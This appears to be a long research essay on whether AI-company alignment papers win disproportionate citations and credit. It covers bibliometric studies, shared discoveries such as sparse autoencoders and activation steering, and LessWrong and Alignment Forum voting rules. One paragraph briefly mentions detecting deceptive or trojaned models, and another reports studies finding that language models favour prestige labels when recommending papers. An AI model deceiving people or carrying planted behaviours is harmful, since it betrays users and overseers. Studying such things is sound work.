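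The largest omission is OpenAI's 2022 paper *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, which had about 13,000 citations, more than all 607 of MIT's papers combined. The dataset held only an earlier version with no citations recorded. Including the cited version would raise OpenAI's average from 278 to over 470 and the companies' share of all citations from 60 to 63 percent. It would also put OpenAI ahead of Anthropic in the safety ranking. Because one paper can change the ranking, the totals are a poor guide to how many citations a typical company author can expect.

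Both of these omissions make the companies' share look smaller than it was. Selective publication could have the opposite effect, because a company that releases only its strongest results will have a high average even if its research as a whole is no better than a university's. Strauss and colleagues mention reports that Google DeepMind has been holding back research for competitive reasons, but this could remove strong papers as easily as weak ones.

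The study also leaves out government institutes, independent researchers, every university outside the United States, and nonprofits such as Redwood Research. It therefore cannot show whether an Anthropic paper receives more citations than a comparable one from a nonprofit.

### Company money and earlier counts

Gnewuch and Ruas (2025), in *Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact*, looked at who paid for the research rather than who employed the authors. They took about 49,800 papers from ten leading AI conferences and identified funders mainly from the acknowledgements. Papers with company funding averaged 304 citations (median 86), compared with 171 (median 44) for papers with public or non-profit funding and 49 (median 10) for papers that named no funder.

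Company-funded papers averaged more than six times as many citations as unfunded papers, but only 1.8 times as many as publicly funded ones. Publicly funded papers averaged 3.5 times as many citations as unfunded ones. Some of that advantage must reflect selection, because public funders try to pick good projects.

Company funding and company employment overlap only partly. A university paper that lists a Google grant in its acknowledgements counts as company-funded even if none of its authors works for a company, while a paper by a company's own staff may count as unfunded if it lists no funder. The study is therefore better evidence about the effects of company funding than of company affiliation.

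Gnewuch and Ruas also report that 12 percent of company-funded papers had high citation impact, against 4 percent of publicly funded papers and 2 percent of unfunded ones. These percentages exaggerate the gap. Each is a group's h-index divided by its number of papers, where the h-index is the largest number h for which h papers have at least h citations each. The h-index was 570 for the 4,801 company-funded papers and 893 for the 25,190 publicly funded ones, so a company-funded paper needed 570 citations to count as high-impact, while a publicly funded one needed 893. This threshold rises with the size of the group, so a large group gets a lower percentage than a small one even if their papers are equally good.

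The overall link between funding and citations was weak, with a correlation of 0.133. Gnewuch and Ruas write that funding type accounts for 13.3 percent of the variance in citations, but the share of variance explained is the square of the correlation, which is under 2 percent. Most of the variation is among papers with the same type of funding.

They also tested whether company-funded research is insular. Company-funded papers cited other company-funded papers about 2 percent more than papers with other kinds of funding did. Publicly funded and unfunded papers showed an even stronger preference for their own kind, so this preference is not unique to industry. It also probably does not explain the companies' lead, because company-funded papers are only about a tenth of the sample and can supply few citations to each other. The lead requires citations from outside the group, and by 2021 papers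 at the top conferences were citing company-funded work more often than its share of papers would predict.

Older studies mostly found that company papers draw more citations. Färber and Tampakis (2023), in *Analyzing the Impact of Companies on AI Research Based on Publications*, compared a decade of AI papers from companies and universities. Papers with at least one company author had significantly more citations and considerably more attention online. Färber and Tampakis also describe a study by Klinger and colleagues of about 90,000 preprints, which found a company advantage even after controlling for year, topic and number of institutions. This makes it less likely that the gap in the newer data appears only because year wasn't controlled for.

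In Färber and Tampakis's survey of earlier work, only Hartmann and Henkel did not find significantly higher citation counts for company papers. They examined 15,000 articles from five AI conferences between 2004 and 2016, so the advantage may be fairly recent. That would fit the growing cost of AI experiments since then, but the studies also differ in their methods and in the conferences they cover.

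### A wider count of safety papers

Companies write a much smaller share of safety research when the count includes everyone. A 2026 dataset covers all 55,794 papers accepted by three leading machine-learning conferences (ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS) from 2019 to mid-2026. Using titles and abstracts, a language model classified 2,328 of these papers as AI safety research, most from 2024 or later. The dataset's creators then searched the full texts for safety organisations in the author affiliations and acknowledgements.

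They credited a company with leading a paper only if its own staff had led the work. By that rule, Google DeepMind led 42 of the safety papers, but it had authors on 107. OpenAI had authors on 74 and Anthropic on 51. By these counts, the three companies together had authors on at most about 10 percent of the safety papers. The search may have missed some affiliations, and it covers only conference papers, while much of the companies' safety work appears on their own websites.

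This is consistent with the 37 percent in the comparison of eleven institutions. That figure is the companies' share of the work at five companies and six universities, and most people who write conference papers on safety work elsewhere. Nobody has counted the citations to papers from those other institutions, so the companies' advantage in the wider field is unknown. It would be far larger than the first comparison suggests if their share of citations held steady while their share of papers fell to 10 percent, but including citations to the other papers would lower their share of citations too.

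In the dataset, two other organisations led more papers than Google DeepMind. MATS, a fellowship programme that pairs new alignment researchers with established mentors, led 48, and Mila, an AI institute in Montreal, led 46. Mila's figure is inflated, however, because the rule for deciding who led a paper was looser for non-companies.

Google DeepMind led 42 of its 107 papers, so a study that gave it full credit for all of them would include 65 that other organisations led. Joint papers are common elsewhere in AI. *Investigating Industry-Academia Collaboration in Artificial Intelligence* (Yamauchi and Katsurai, 2024) found 1,919 papers with both company and university authors among 20,549 at two conferences, and academics led most of the joint papers. Fractional counting avoids overcrediting companies for such papers, but it can give the more famous institution too little credit. When a famous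 co-author draws readers to a whole paper, as Merton's laureates described, fractional counting assigns most of the resulting citations to the less famous institution.

Nobody appears to have published a citation network for these 2,328 papers. The dataset's creators suggest one as future work, partly to see whether papers from safety organisations cite independent researchers. Network studies of the field have so far relied on co-authorship. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* uses co-authorship because citations are a noisy sign of who has influenced whom. *What holds AI safety together*, by a group of social science PhD students, maps the co-authors of 200 safety papers from 2015 to 2025. It finds that universities are the most central institutions and that the frontier companies are "surprisingly insular". A company can therefore lead the field in citations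 while having few co-authorship ties to the rest of it.

### Why company papers might draw more citations

Company researchers may earn their extra citations by running experiments that nobody else has the computing power or model access to run. Companies lead on alignment and testing, which fits this explanation because such research often needs access to a strong model, while much research on ethics and bias does not. But companies also have commercial reasons to prefer alignment and testing, which make their products more usable. Microsoft fits the explanation less well, since it has as much money for computing as almost anyone but its papers average 32 citations.

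Some company papers describe tools or methods that other researchers use and therefore have to cite. Gnewuch and Ruas give the example of the paper on PyTorch, Meta's software library for building neural networks. In alignment, the clearest case is the OpenAI paper missing from the eleven-institution comparison. That paper showed how to use human ratings to make a language model follow instructions, an approach OpenAI also used for ChatGPT. A handful of papers like this could produce most of a gap in averages, but not the gap in medians that Gnewuch and Ruas found, where the middle company-funded paper had 86 citations and the middle publicly funded one had 44.

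If usefulness explained the gap more generally, researchers elsewhere should cite well-resourced teams largely for their methods. In *Tracing Research Inequality in NLP*, Liang and Yu trained a classifier to sort citations in language-processing research from 2010 to 2022 by purpose: background, use of a method, or comparison of results. When poorly resourced teams cited well-resourced ones, the share of citations for using a method fell over the period from about 33 percent to about 26 percent, according to the paper's trend line. Among all citations, that share fell only from about 31 percent to 29 percent.

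Liang and Yu conclude that poorer teams increasingly lack the means to build on the work of richer ones. Authors also have more freedom to pick a familiar name for a background citation, because several papers would often serve equally well. Liang and Yu's evidence on companies is indirect, because they define "well-resourced" as the top tenth of institutions by estimated research spending, which includes universities. The estimates depend heavily on how many papers and citations an institution already has. The data also end before ChatGPT's release, so they miss most of the period in which company models became standard research tools.

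Company papers may also be better. Färber and Tampakis cite evidence that researchers whose work already had a high average impact were more likely to move from universities to industry. Part of the companies' citation lead would then come from hiring researchers who were already highly cited. This supports the quality explanation only if those earlier citations reflected the quality of the researchers' work. Hartmann and Henkel judged company and academic papers to be of comparable scientific quality on average, but they only covered papers up to 2016.

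*Visibility Is Not Disruption*, a student project by Chow and Poon, compared two measures of impact across 399,881 AI papers from 2010 to 2021. After adjustment, a company paper had a 19.3 percent chance of being in the most cited tenth of its year, compared with 9.4 percent for an academic paper. The other measure, the disruption index, is high when later papers cite a work but not the earlier papers it built on, as they might if it had replaced them. Company papers had a 7.8 percent chance of reaching the top tenth on this index, compared with 10.3 percent for academic papers.

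The results are evidence against the idea that company papers get more citations because they change the direction of research more often. They are weaker evidence about quality in general, since a careful experiment that extends earlier work can be excellent without displacing it. Chow and Poon warn that the index does not measure scientific quality.

Publicity may also contribute, since companies already have an audience and journalists often cover their announcements. The greater online attention that Färber and Tampakis found is consistent with this, but people also share papers because they think them important. In the trial that Gorelik describes, random promotion raised citations by 28 percent, whereas company papers in the eleven-institution comparison averaged about 250 percent more citations than university papers. Publicity on the scale of that trial could explain only a small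 part of this difference. However, an OpenAI announcement reaches far more people than a recommendation network for academics, and a large number of early citations can attract more.

The remaining explanation is prestige, the extra citations a paper would get from a company's name alone if its content, usefulness and publicity were the same. Nobody has measured this for alignment papers. Outside alignment, Tomkins and colleagues found that a company's name clearly helped papers in peer review, but Azoulay and colleagues found that a rise in status added few citations to older papers. If alignment is similar, prestige probably adds something to the companies' citations but is unlikely to account for most of a gap this large. Microsoft's average also suggests this, since its name is at least as well known as Anthropic's.

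### When language models choose the references

Researchers increasingly ask language models which papers to cite, which may widen an existing lead in citations, whether or not it was earned. *LLMs sharpen the Matthew effect in citations* (2026) describes two studies by Algaba and colleagues. In the first, they gave GPT-4, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 the abstracts of 166 machine-learning papers and asked for suitable references. The suggestions had much higher median citation counts than the papers' own references, even after controls for year, venue, title length and number of authors. The pattern persisted in a second study of about 10,000 papers and 275,000 suggested references. *Who Gets Cited?* (2025), which also summarises this work, notes that human biases by gender, ethnicity and country were weaker in the models' suggestions, or even slightly corrected.

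Newer models show a similar tendency. In *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters* (2026), the real papers that ten models cited had median citation counts of 359 to 1,132, depending on the model, while the median paper in the same fields had 50 to 100. This comparison overstates the models' bias, because human reference lists also favour highly cited papers. Algaba and colleagues made a fairer comparison, between each model's suggestions and the references people had chosen for the same paper.

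Models might favour famous papers because they see signs of status, or because those papers appear more often in their training data. Jinadu, Ghazvinian and colleagues (2026), in *Authority Bias in Conversational Search Engines for Academic Paper Recommendation*, tested the effect of visible status. They showed eight models a question and ten papers and asked for the best one. They then swapped the authors, affiliations, venues and citation counts between high-status and low-status papers, leaving titles and abstracts unchanged. The models changed 39.2 percent of their recommendations.

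Before the label swap, high-status papers made up 30 percent of the candidates and received 52 percent of the recommendations. With low-status labels, the same papers received 32.5 percent, so most of their lead had depended on the labels. Low-status papers given high-status labels rose from 12 to 20 percent of the recommendations, which was no more than their share of the candidates. Some of the individual changes may be noise, because the models ran at default settings, which can produce different answers to the same prompt.

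A strongly worded instruction to ignore prestige cut the share of recommendations that changed from 44 to 31 percent. Mentions of prestige in the models' explanations fell more, from 32 to 8 percent, so a researcher who read only the explanations would overestimate how well the instruction worked.

Some of Jinadu and colleagues' results suggest that a company's name has little direct effect on which papers language models recommend. In a pilot with three small models, venue mattered most, and affiliation had almost no weight once the researchers accounted for venue, citation counts and the authors' own records. Alignment was among the least affected of the 25 topics; 27 percent of its recommendations changed. When the researchers gave a middling paper elite labels, GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 chose it slightly less often than they would have by chance, though some smaller models chose it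 more often. Company papers in alignment would therefore benefit mainly from their existing citations and their authors' records. They would benefit more when a model suggests references from memory than when it chooses from a list.

AI models can still favor highly cited papers when every sign of status is hidden. In *When AI Writes, Who Gets Cited?*, Alemohammad, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave eleven models random sets of 30 papers from a collection of 120 real papers on one machine-learning topic, with invented authors, shuffled dates and no venues or citation counts. When each model could cite at most ten papers, the twelve most cited papers in the collection received 23 to 30 percent of each model's citations, compared with about 16 percent under random choice. Without that limit, the models cited most of the papers in each set and showed no such preference.

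The excess concentration comes from the models' shared preference for certain titles and abstracts. Fame does not explain it, because the models were not shown which papers were famous and the collection excluded both obscure and very highly cited work. Eight human experts who did part of the same task showed no comparable shared preference, although one of them did most of the experts' work. Models from different companies agreed with one another almost as much as models from the same company, and the best mixture of all eleven models still had more than half of the excess concentration. Checking one model's suggestions against another's therefore gives an author a much less independent second opinion than it seems to.

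## Who gets the credit when several groups reach the same alignment result?

In the best-documented case in alignment, a famous company and a little-known group published the same method within three weeks of each other. Later authors often credit both, but at least one account says the work began with the company's paper, although outsiders had already started it.

Cases where several groups reach the same result are the closest thing to a fair comparison without an experiment. Company papers and university papers usually differ in topic and resources as well as in who wrote them. When two groups publish the same idea, the idea can't explain why one group gets more credit, but the groups' standing might. Merton studied multiple discoveries for this reason. The comparison is still only roughly fair, because one group may have clearly published first, tested the idea more thoroughly or explained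 it better.

### Three versions of one method

A language model turns text into long lists of numbers, called activations. Researchers would like to interpret each number, or neuron, separately, but a neuron often responds to unrelated things. In one small model, a single neuron responded to academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text. According to the superposition hypothesis, this happens because a model stores more concepts, or features, than it has neurons, and represents each feature with its own combination of neurons. Dictionary learning is a way to recover the features by looking for a list of directions, the "dictionary", such that every activation is roughly a sum of a few of them.

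Yun, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Transformer visualization via dictionary learning*, applied this to BERT, a 12-layer language model. They wrote each activation x as

x = Φα + ε

where the columns of Φ are the dictionary's directions, α says how much of each direction to use and is mostly zeros, and ε is a small error. One direction responded to "left" as a verb, as in leaving a room. A simple classifier that used only this direction could tell the verb from other uses of the word about as well as a version of BERT trained to label parts of speech. Two of the four authors, including Yann LeCun, worked at Facebook's AI laboratory, so even this early paper did not come entirely from outside large companies.

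In September 2022, Anthropic researchers published *Toy Models of Superposition*, which suggested dictionary learning as one of three ways to deal with superposition. Lee Sharkey, Dan Braun and Beren Millidge took up the suggestion in a report on the Alignment Forum later that year. They used a sparse autoencoder, a small network that learns the dictionary and computes the coefficients in a single step. Hoagy Cunningham, Logan Riggs Smith and Robert Huben repeated and extended their work in further informal reports.

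This work led to a full paper by Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues (2023), *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*. Their autoencoder takes an activation x, computes a list of coefficients c, and uses c to build a reconstruction x̂. Training minimises

‖x − x̂‖² + α‖c‖₁

The first term penalises reconstruction errors. The second adds up the sizes of the coefficients, which pushes most of them to zero, and α sets how strong this push is.

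To test whether the features made sense, Cunningham and colleagues had one language model describe each feature from examples of text that activated it. A second model used the description to predict how strongly the feature would respond to other text. These predictions were more accurate for the autoencoder's features than for individual neurons or for directions from older statistical methods, though the advantage nearly vanished in the last layer of the model under study. The researchers also needed fewer edits to change that model's answer to a simple sentence-completion task than with one of the older methods. But the autoencoder's reconstructions lost information. Replacing one layer's activations with them raised the model's perplexity, a measure of how badly it predicts text, from 25 to 40.

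Cunningham and colleagues posted their paper on 15 September 2023, and Anthropic published *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) on 4 October. The Anthropic team trained sparse autoencoders on a very small language model, with dictionaries of 512 to 131,072 features. They examined some features closely, including one for Arabic script and several for base64, a way of encoding data as text. Larger dictionaries split broad features into narrower ones. The team also trained a second model from a different random start and looked for each feature's closest match in it. The median correlation was 0.72, compared with 0.46 for neurons, which suggests that the features were not just accidents of one training run.

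| | Yun and colleagues | Cunningham and colleagues | Bricken and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published | March 2021 | 15 September 2023 | 4 October 2023 |
| Authors | 4 | 5 | 24 |
| Affiliations | Facebook AI Research, UC Berkeley, New York University | EleutherAI, MATS, Bristol AI Safety Centre, Apollo Research | Anthropic |
| Model studied | BERT, 12 layers | Pythia-70M and Pythia-410M, two public models | A one-layer model trained for the study |
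| Training data for the autoencoder | None used | 5 to 50 million activations | 8 billion activations |
| Format | Preprint and a website for exploring the results | Preprint, then a peer-reviewed conference paper | Web report with interactive displays |

### How the groups credited one another

Both 2023 papers credit earlier work generously. Cunningham and colleagues cite *Toy Models of Superposition* for the hypothesis, say that Sharkey's report motivated their work, and describe Yun's approach as similar. They do not cite Anthropic's October paper, which wasn't public when they first posted theirs.

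Bricken and colleagues discuss each of the outsiders' reports. They call the Cunningham paper a parallel investigation and write that Sharkey's group "deserve credit" for focusing on sparse autoencoders when Anthropic was exploring them as one approach among several. They also cite Yun and colleagues, but say that they found an "undercomplete" set of features, meaning fewer features than dimensions. Yun and colleagues describe their dictionary as typically overcomplete, meaning it has more features than dimensions. Superposition requires more features than dimensions, so Anthropic's description makes the 2021 paper look less like a forerunner than Yun and colleagues' own description does. Anthropic's announcement of *Towards Monosemanticity* (2023) gives less of this history. Its abstract mentions earlier efforts in neuroscience, machine learning and statistics but names nobody.

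The two groups were not fully independent. Each group thanked people from the other in its paper's acknowledgements, and the outsiders were answering a question that Anthropic had posed. Who came first therefore depends on the contribution. Anthropic has the best claim to posing the question, Sharkey's group to using sparse autoencoders to answer it, and Yun's group to using dictionary learning on this type of language model. Other researchers had used a sparse autoencoder on word representations in 2018.

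Later authors treated the two 2023 papers less equally. In *Mechanistic?* (2024), a history of the field that is largely about neglected predecessors, Naomi Saphra and Sarah Wiegreffe cite both papers as sources for the method, but they write that Anthropic's results "inspired a flurry of followup work" and list eleven examples. One of the eleven is a 2024 paper by Braun, Sharkey and two others. Braun and Sharkey had published the approach in 2022, before Anthropic did, so presenting their later work as a follow-up to Anthropic's gives the company too much credit. The mistake is small, and Anthropic's results may well have influenced the 2024 paper, but it is the kind of mistake Merton's laureates described.

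Citation counts would be an unreliable way to check whether this is typical. The conference version of the Cunningham paper lists its authors in a different order, so it also appears in reference lists as Huben, Cunningham and colleagues (2024). In 2026, for example, *Improving Robustness In Sparse Autoencoders via Masked Regularization* cited it under Cunningham's name and *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?* under Huben's, next to Anthropic's paper. A database that treats the two versions as separate works will split the paper's citations between them. Anthropic's paper is a web page, which some databases miss altogether, as Strauss and colleagues found with OpenAlex. A more informative check would be to count how many later papers cite both works, only Anthropic's, or only the outsiders'.

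### What differed besides the name

Even if Anthropic's paper did get more credit, its authors' employer is only one possible reason. Anthropic trained its autoencoders on at least 160 times as much data, and its researchers reported that more data made the features sharper and easier to interpret. They also made progress on a problem the smaller group had left open. When Cunningham and colleagues applied their method to the model's MLP layers, where much of its computation happens, many features were "dead", meaning they never activated. In a dictionary with twice as many features as neurons, sometimes fewer than half were active enough to interpret. Bricken and colleagues periodically reset dead features during training and included advice on training autoencoders.

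The outsiders' paper had advantages too. It studied more realistic models, existing ones with several layers, whereas Anthropic's model had only one. It also compared the new method with more of the older ones. A single training run took less than an hour on one graphics processor, so other researchers could repeat it without much hardware.

Anthropic did much more to help readers see the results. Visitors to its report could browse the features from 90 dictionaries and see the text that activated each one. Anthropic had also shown its preliminary results to outside researchers and published their comments with the paper. One of them, Neel Nanda, repeated the main experiment on a different model and released two trained autoencoders and a tutorial. Cunningham and colleagues released their code and announced their paper in a LessWrong post titled *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable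 Directions in Language Models*, but offered nothing as easy to explore. Good presentation helps readers and deserves some credit. It also takes staff, and the Anthropic paper had almost five times as many authors as Cunningham and colleagues' paper. But presentation isn't the whole explanation, since Yun and colleagues had also built a website where readers could explore their results.

Anthropic could also do follow-up work that required internal access. In May 2024 it applied the method to Claude 3 Sonnet, a commercial model whose activations only its own staff could examine. Such follow-ups send readers back to the company's first paper. This extra attention comes from access to the model, and the paper would have received it even if nobody had heard of its authors. Surveys such as *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (2026) address how useful sparse autoencoders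 turned out to be, which does not affect who introduced them.

### Activation steering

In activation steering, researchers change what a language model writes by adding a vector to its activations while it runs. Saphra and Wiegreffe trace the idea to work on word representations from about 2013, when researchers found they could add and subtract word vectors in meaningful ways. In 2022 Nishant Subramani and colleagues published a method that used optimisation to find steering vectors that made a language model produce a chosen sentence. In 2023 Alexander Turner and colleagues computed steering vectors more simply, by subtracting a model's activations on one prompt from its activations on a contrasting prompt. Later that year Andy Zou, Dan Hendrycks and colleagues presented a broader set of methods for reading and controlling a model's internal representations, which they called "representation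 engineering".

Yonatan Belinkov, a language-processing researcher at the Technion, publicly called the Zou paper important but complained that it did not engage with about five years of work on the same topics. According to Saphra and Wiegreffe, the neglected work included direct precedents and better baselines.

One might expect a complaint like this about an AI company, but most of the Zou paper's authors worked at universities and nonprofits, including the Center for AI Safety, which Hendrycks directs. A frontier company's name therefore can't explain why the paper became prominent. Hendrycks's existing reputation, the memorable name, and the range of safety problems the paper covered may have helped. The timing may have helped too, since interest in language models had grown enormously after ChatGPT's release in late 2022. The three groups did different things, so steering is a looser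 example of multiple discovery than sparse autoencoders.

Two cases can disprove a simple generalization, but they are too few to estimate how often credit is misallocated or by how much. The sparse autoencoder case shows that outsiders who share a discovery with a company do not always disappear from the record. Cunningham's paper passed peer review, and researchers still cite it three years later. Sharkey later led *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025), a survey of the field's unsolved problems with co-authors from Anthropic and Google DeepMind. But these cases are known because people noticed the earlier work. A discoverer whom everyone overlooked would not be known at all, so famous priority cases probably make the system look fairer than it is.

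### The complaint that alignment researchers rediscover old results

Belinkov's objection is part of a wider complaint that alignment researchers rename or rediscover what academics already know. Stephen Casper, then a doctoral student at MIT, argued this at length in *The Engineer’s Interpretability Sequence*, twelve forum posts from early 2023 about research that tries to explain what happens inside neural networks. He wrote that senior people in the safety community often told newcomers to start projects instead of reading the literature.

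Casper's most detailed example is the vocabulary of superposition. Machine-learning researchers had studied "entangled" representations, in which several concepts share the same neurons, since at least 2012. In 2016 Sanjeev Arora and colleagues described words with several meanings as "polysemous" and their vectors as being in "superposition". In 2017 Chris Olah, who later co-founded Anthropic, and his colleagues described neurons that respond to unrelated things, and in 2020 they called them "polysemantic". According to Casper, the 2020 paper mentioned the research on entanglement without citing any of it, though he considered Anthropic's 2022 discussion much more thorough. Two groups of researchers were working on similar problems under different names, so a newcomer who searched for one name would miss papers that used the other.

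Bricken and colleagues give a reason to treat disentanglement and superposition as separate ideas, though they do not present it as a reply to Casper. Research on disentanglement usually looks for as many factors as a representation has dimensions, whereas superposition involves more features than dimensions. Recovering those features means working out a long list of numbers from a shorter one, which is impossible unless most of the numbers in the long list are zero. This mathematical difference justifies a new method, but it doesn't justify leaving out the older work, which had already described neurons that mix several concepts.

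Some of Casper's other examples are weaker. He argued that explaining a network's mechanisms is much like program synthesis, the automatic writing of programs to fit a specification, and that detecting a deceptive model is almost the same technical problem as detecting a trojan, a harmful behaviour that someone has planted in a model. One commenter objected that it was far too strong to call the first of these a reinvention, another that deception is much harder to define than a trojan, and a third that reinventing ideas can be valuable in itself. The first two objections matter for credit because one group can take credit for another's result only if both have found the same thing. Groups that work on similar problems can still learn from each other.

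Saphra and Wiegreffe, who come from the older language-processing community, give more specific examples. Since about 2016, researchers in that community had been training "probes", simple classifiers that test what information a model's activations contain. They had also learned that a badly designed probe can seem to find more information in random vectors than in a trained model. Newer researchers used similar tools and then had the same arguments over correlation and causation. In 2023 Jacob Andreas, a language-processing researcher, joked that it was the season "when we reinvent probing again".

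Saphra and Wiegreffe accept that Olah's approach was new in computer vision, where he developed it, and that Anthropic's work on induction heads, parts of a model that continue repeated patterns, went beyond earlier studies. They also credit the newcomers with making the whole subject popular. *Unboxing the Black Box* (2025), a review of the field, reports the newcomers' argument that their detailed focus on mechanisms gave deeper insight than earlier methods. Nanda, one of the best-known newcomers, conceded at a 2023 panel that his community had not engaged with the specialised language-processing venues. A rule restricting preprints at those venues had discouraged engagement, and the organisers have since dropped it.

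This pattern differs from a Matthew effect because Belinkov and Andreas are established academics, and many of the people who overlooked their community's work were new to research. Researchers who are eminent in one community can be unknown in another, as the two separate tracks of alignment research also show. Some academics, in turn, could not have cited the newcomers' work because they never saw it. Until mid-2023 most of that work appeared on forums, in chat groups or at invitation-only workshops, and some of the newcomers opposed formal publication because they feared it would speed up dangerous AI.

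But separation can turn into cumulative advantage. Saphra and Wiegreffe note that popular guides for newcomers often start their reading lists in 2021 or 2022, around the time of Anthropic's first papers on language models. People who learn the field from such a guide will cite the papers it lists, and their own readers will find those papers first, so the early gap grows even if nobody prefers a famous name.

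### Credit that disappears without bias

Some credit disappears because an idea has succeeded, which Merton called "obliteration by incorporation". Textbooks and reviews absorb the idea, later authors cite those instead of the original paper, and eventually they cite nothing. Cunningham and colleagues cite a 1975 paper by Kunihiko Fukushima for the ReLU, a simple function that sets negative numbers to zero. Bricken and colleagues use the same function without citing a source, as most papers now do. Nobody would consider this dishonest, but it means Fukushima's citation count no longer reflects how many people use the function.

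Originators also lose credit when people name an idea after whoever made it popular. The statistician Stephen Stigler proposed in 1980 that no scientific discovery is named after its original discoverer. He called this Stigler's law and, to make it true of itself, credited the idea to Merton. Names usually catch on among people who arrived later and learned of the idea from its best-known user.

Alignment researchers rarely name methods after people, but they can credit a method to the wrong paper in the same way. In activation patching, researchers copy activations from one run of a model into another to see which of them change the output. In a 2022 guide to the field, Nanda attributed the technique to a paper by Kevin Meng and colleagues from that year. Saphra and Wiegreffe point out that two other groups, led by Jesse Vig and Atticus Geiger, had already applied it to neural networks in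 2020. Meng's paper used it to edit facts stored in a language model, a striking application through which readers could easily have learned of the technique. Meng and colleagues were academics, so their paper could become the standard reference without a company behind it.

Once an idea has become too familiar to cite, authors who use it cite nobody. If a populariser gets the credit, authors cite the populariser's paper instead of the original, though the populariser may be no more eminent than the discoverer. Showing a Matthew effect would require many cases of shared discovery, chosen before anyone looked at who got the credit. Authors would have to consistently cite the better-known group, even when the lesser-known group had published first and done comparable work.

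## Does attention on LessWrong and the Alignment Forum follow the author or the argument?

LessWrong and the Alignment Forum give established authors several small advantages before anyone has read their posts. It is unknown how much these advantages affect which posts succeed, because the experiment on LessWrong covered only 17 posts and the stronger evidence comes from other sites. This matters for who gets credit, since alignment researchers often publish an idea on a forum long before a full paper, as Sharkey's group did with sparse autoencoders.

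### How votes decide what people see

One of the lists on LessWrong's front page, called Latest, ranks posts by karma and age. According to the FAQ of LessWrong, the list uses the same formula as Hacker News, a link-sharing site popular with programmers. *How Hacker News ranking really works* (2013) analysed that site's front page over several days and found the published formula mostly accurate:

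score = (votes − 1)^0.8 / (age in hours + 2)^1.8

LessWrong's ranking uses karma in place of votes, may use different constants, and also adjusts for topic. By default it boosts posts about rationality and "world modeling". The site's team made this change when AI posts seemed about to crowd out everything else. An alignment post therefore needs somewhat more karma than a post on rationality to reach the same position.

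Karma differs from a count of votes because some users' votes are worth more. Readers can cast a normal vote with one click or a strong vote by holding the button down. LessWrong's *Vote strength* lists what each is worth at different levels of user karma, which is the sum of the karma on everything a user has written. Some of the levels are:

| Voter's karma | Normal vote | Strong vote |
|---|---|---|
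| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 100 | 1 | 3 |
| 1,000 | 2 | 6 |
| 10,000 | 2 | 9 |
| 25,000 | 2 | 10 |
| 100,000 | 2 | 13 |
| 500,000 | 2 | 16 |

Suppose two equally good posts, P and Q, appear at the same moment, and both authors have 500 karma. New posts start with their author's own strong vote, so each begins with 5 points. P's first reader has 25,000 karma and strong-upvotes it, which takes it to 15. Q's first reader likes it just as much and also strong-upvotes it, but has only just joined, so Q goes to 6.

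If nobody else votes and LessWrong uses Hacker News's constants, post P will have the same score after 39 hours that post Q has after 24. P therefore stays in view about 15 hours longer, and some of the extra readers will vote for it, even though the two posts differed only in who happened to read them first.

The automatic first vote also directly favours established authors. A post by an author with 25,000 karma starts with 10 points, while a newcomer's starts with 1. The nine-point gap matters little for a post that ends up with 200, but in the first hour it could decide which of two posts appears higher on the page.

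This feedback is much shorter-lived than the feedback in citations, where a highly cited paper can keep attracting citations for decades. With the same constants, a week-old post needs about 68 times as much karma as a day-old one to rank beside it, so even a very popular post soon drops off the list.

LessWrong's front page can also bring back old posts. *Enriched tab is now the default LW Frontpage experience for logged-in users* describes a front page that takes half its posts from Latest and half from a recommendation engine, which learns from what people click on, read and vote for. The first version raised clicks by 20 to 30 percent, but it did so by showing the posts with the most clickbait-like titles. This suggests that some attention follows the title rather than the author or the argument. The team then required half of the recommendations to be more than a year old and another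 30 percent to be at least a month old. LessWrong rents the engine from an outside company and does not know exactly how it works, so it is unclear whether it favours well-known authors.

Moderators also choose about three posts a week to feature as "curated". They email these to a list that had more than 30,000 subscribers in January 2025, and over half of the subscribers typically open the email. A moderator can therefore bring readers to a good post by an unknown author that started slowly, although posts with little karma are harder for moderators to notice.

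### Do the vote weights favour established authors?

LessWrong says it weights votes so that users who have earned the community's trust have more influence than new sign-ups. One user recalled that part of the purpose was to stop waves of newcomers from swamping the site's culture. The weights could also entrench a consensus, because people earn karma by writing what existing users like, and karma gives them stronger votes with which to reward similar writing.

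However, giving established users more voting weight favours established authors only if those users prefer one another's posts, apart from the vote that authors automatically give themselves. The weights also rise fairly slowly with karma. Going from 1,000 to 25,000 karma raises a strong vote from 6 points to 10, and a normal vote never counts for more than 2. Their effect therefore depends on how often people use strong votes. One user who checked six weeks of their own voting found that they had strongly upvoted somewhere between 5 and 25 percent of posts, and hardly any comments.

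Every year LessWrong holds a review in which users vote again on posts that are at least a year old. In the second review, the site's team compared the votes of users with at least 1,000 karma to those of all users, and found no major differences around the top ten. This is limited evidence that new and established users mostly agree about the best posts. If they do, changing the weights of their votes would have little effect on the top of the ranking. It could still matter for an ordinary post in its first few hours, when two or three people decide its score.

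### Who can post on the Alignment Forum

The Alignment Forum selects its authors more directly. Its FAQ from about August 2021, *How do I get started in AI Alignment research?*, put the number of full members at 50 to 100. They could post without review and promote other people's LessWrong posts to the forum. Members came from organisations such as DeepMind, OpenAI and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, or worked with people there. Everything on the Alignment Forum also appears on LessWrong, with an omega symbol beside the title. Only members' votes add to the forum's separate karma score.

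Working on alignment professionally is not enough to become a member of the Alignment Forum. The FAQ advises people to post good work on LessWrong until several members are excited about it. In *How does one get invited to the Alignment Forum*, a moderator said the test was whether they would reliably promote the candidate's comments. A moderator also listed two other expected ways in: being "someone whose name I recognize" for good alignment work, and attending certain events. Posting on LessWrong depends on what people write, while the other two routes depend at least partly on whom they know or who has heard of them.

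In a comment on *The Alignment Forum should have more transparent membership standards*, a doctoral student in interpretability said they had applied for membership twice in 2020 and heard nothing, even though the second application included details of their research. They got a response only when a co-author who was already a member contacted a moderator. The moderator suggested posting the work on LessWrong, from which it could be promoted to the Alignment Forum, but the two researchers posted it from the member's account instead.

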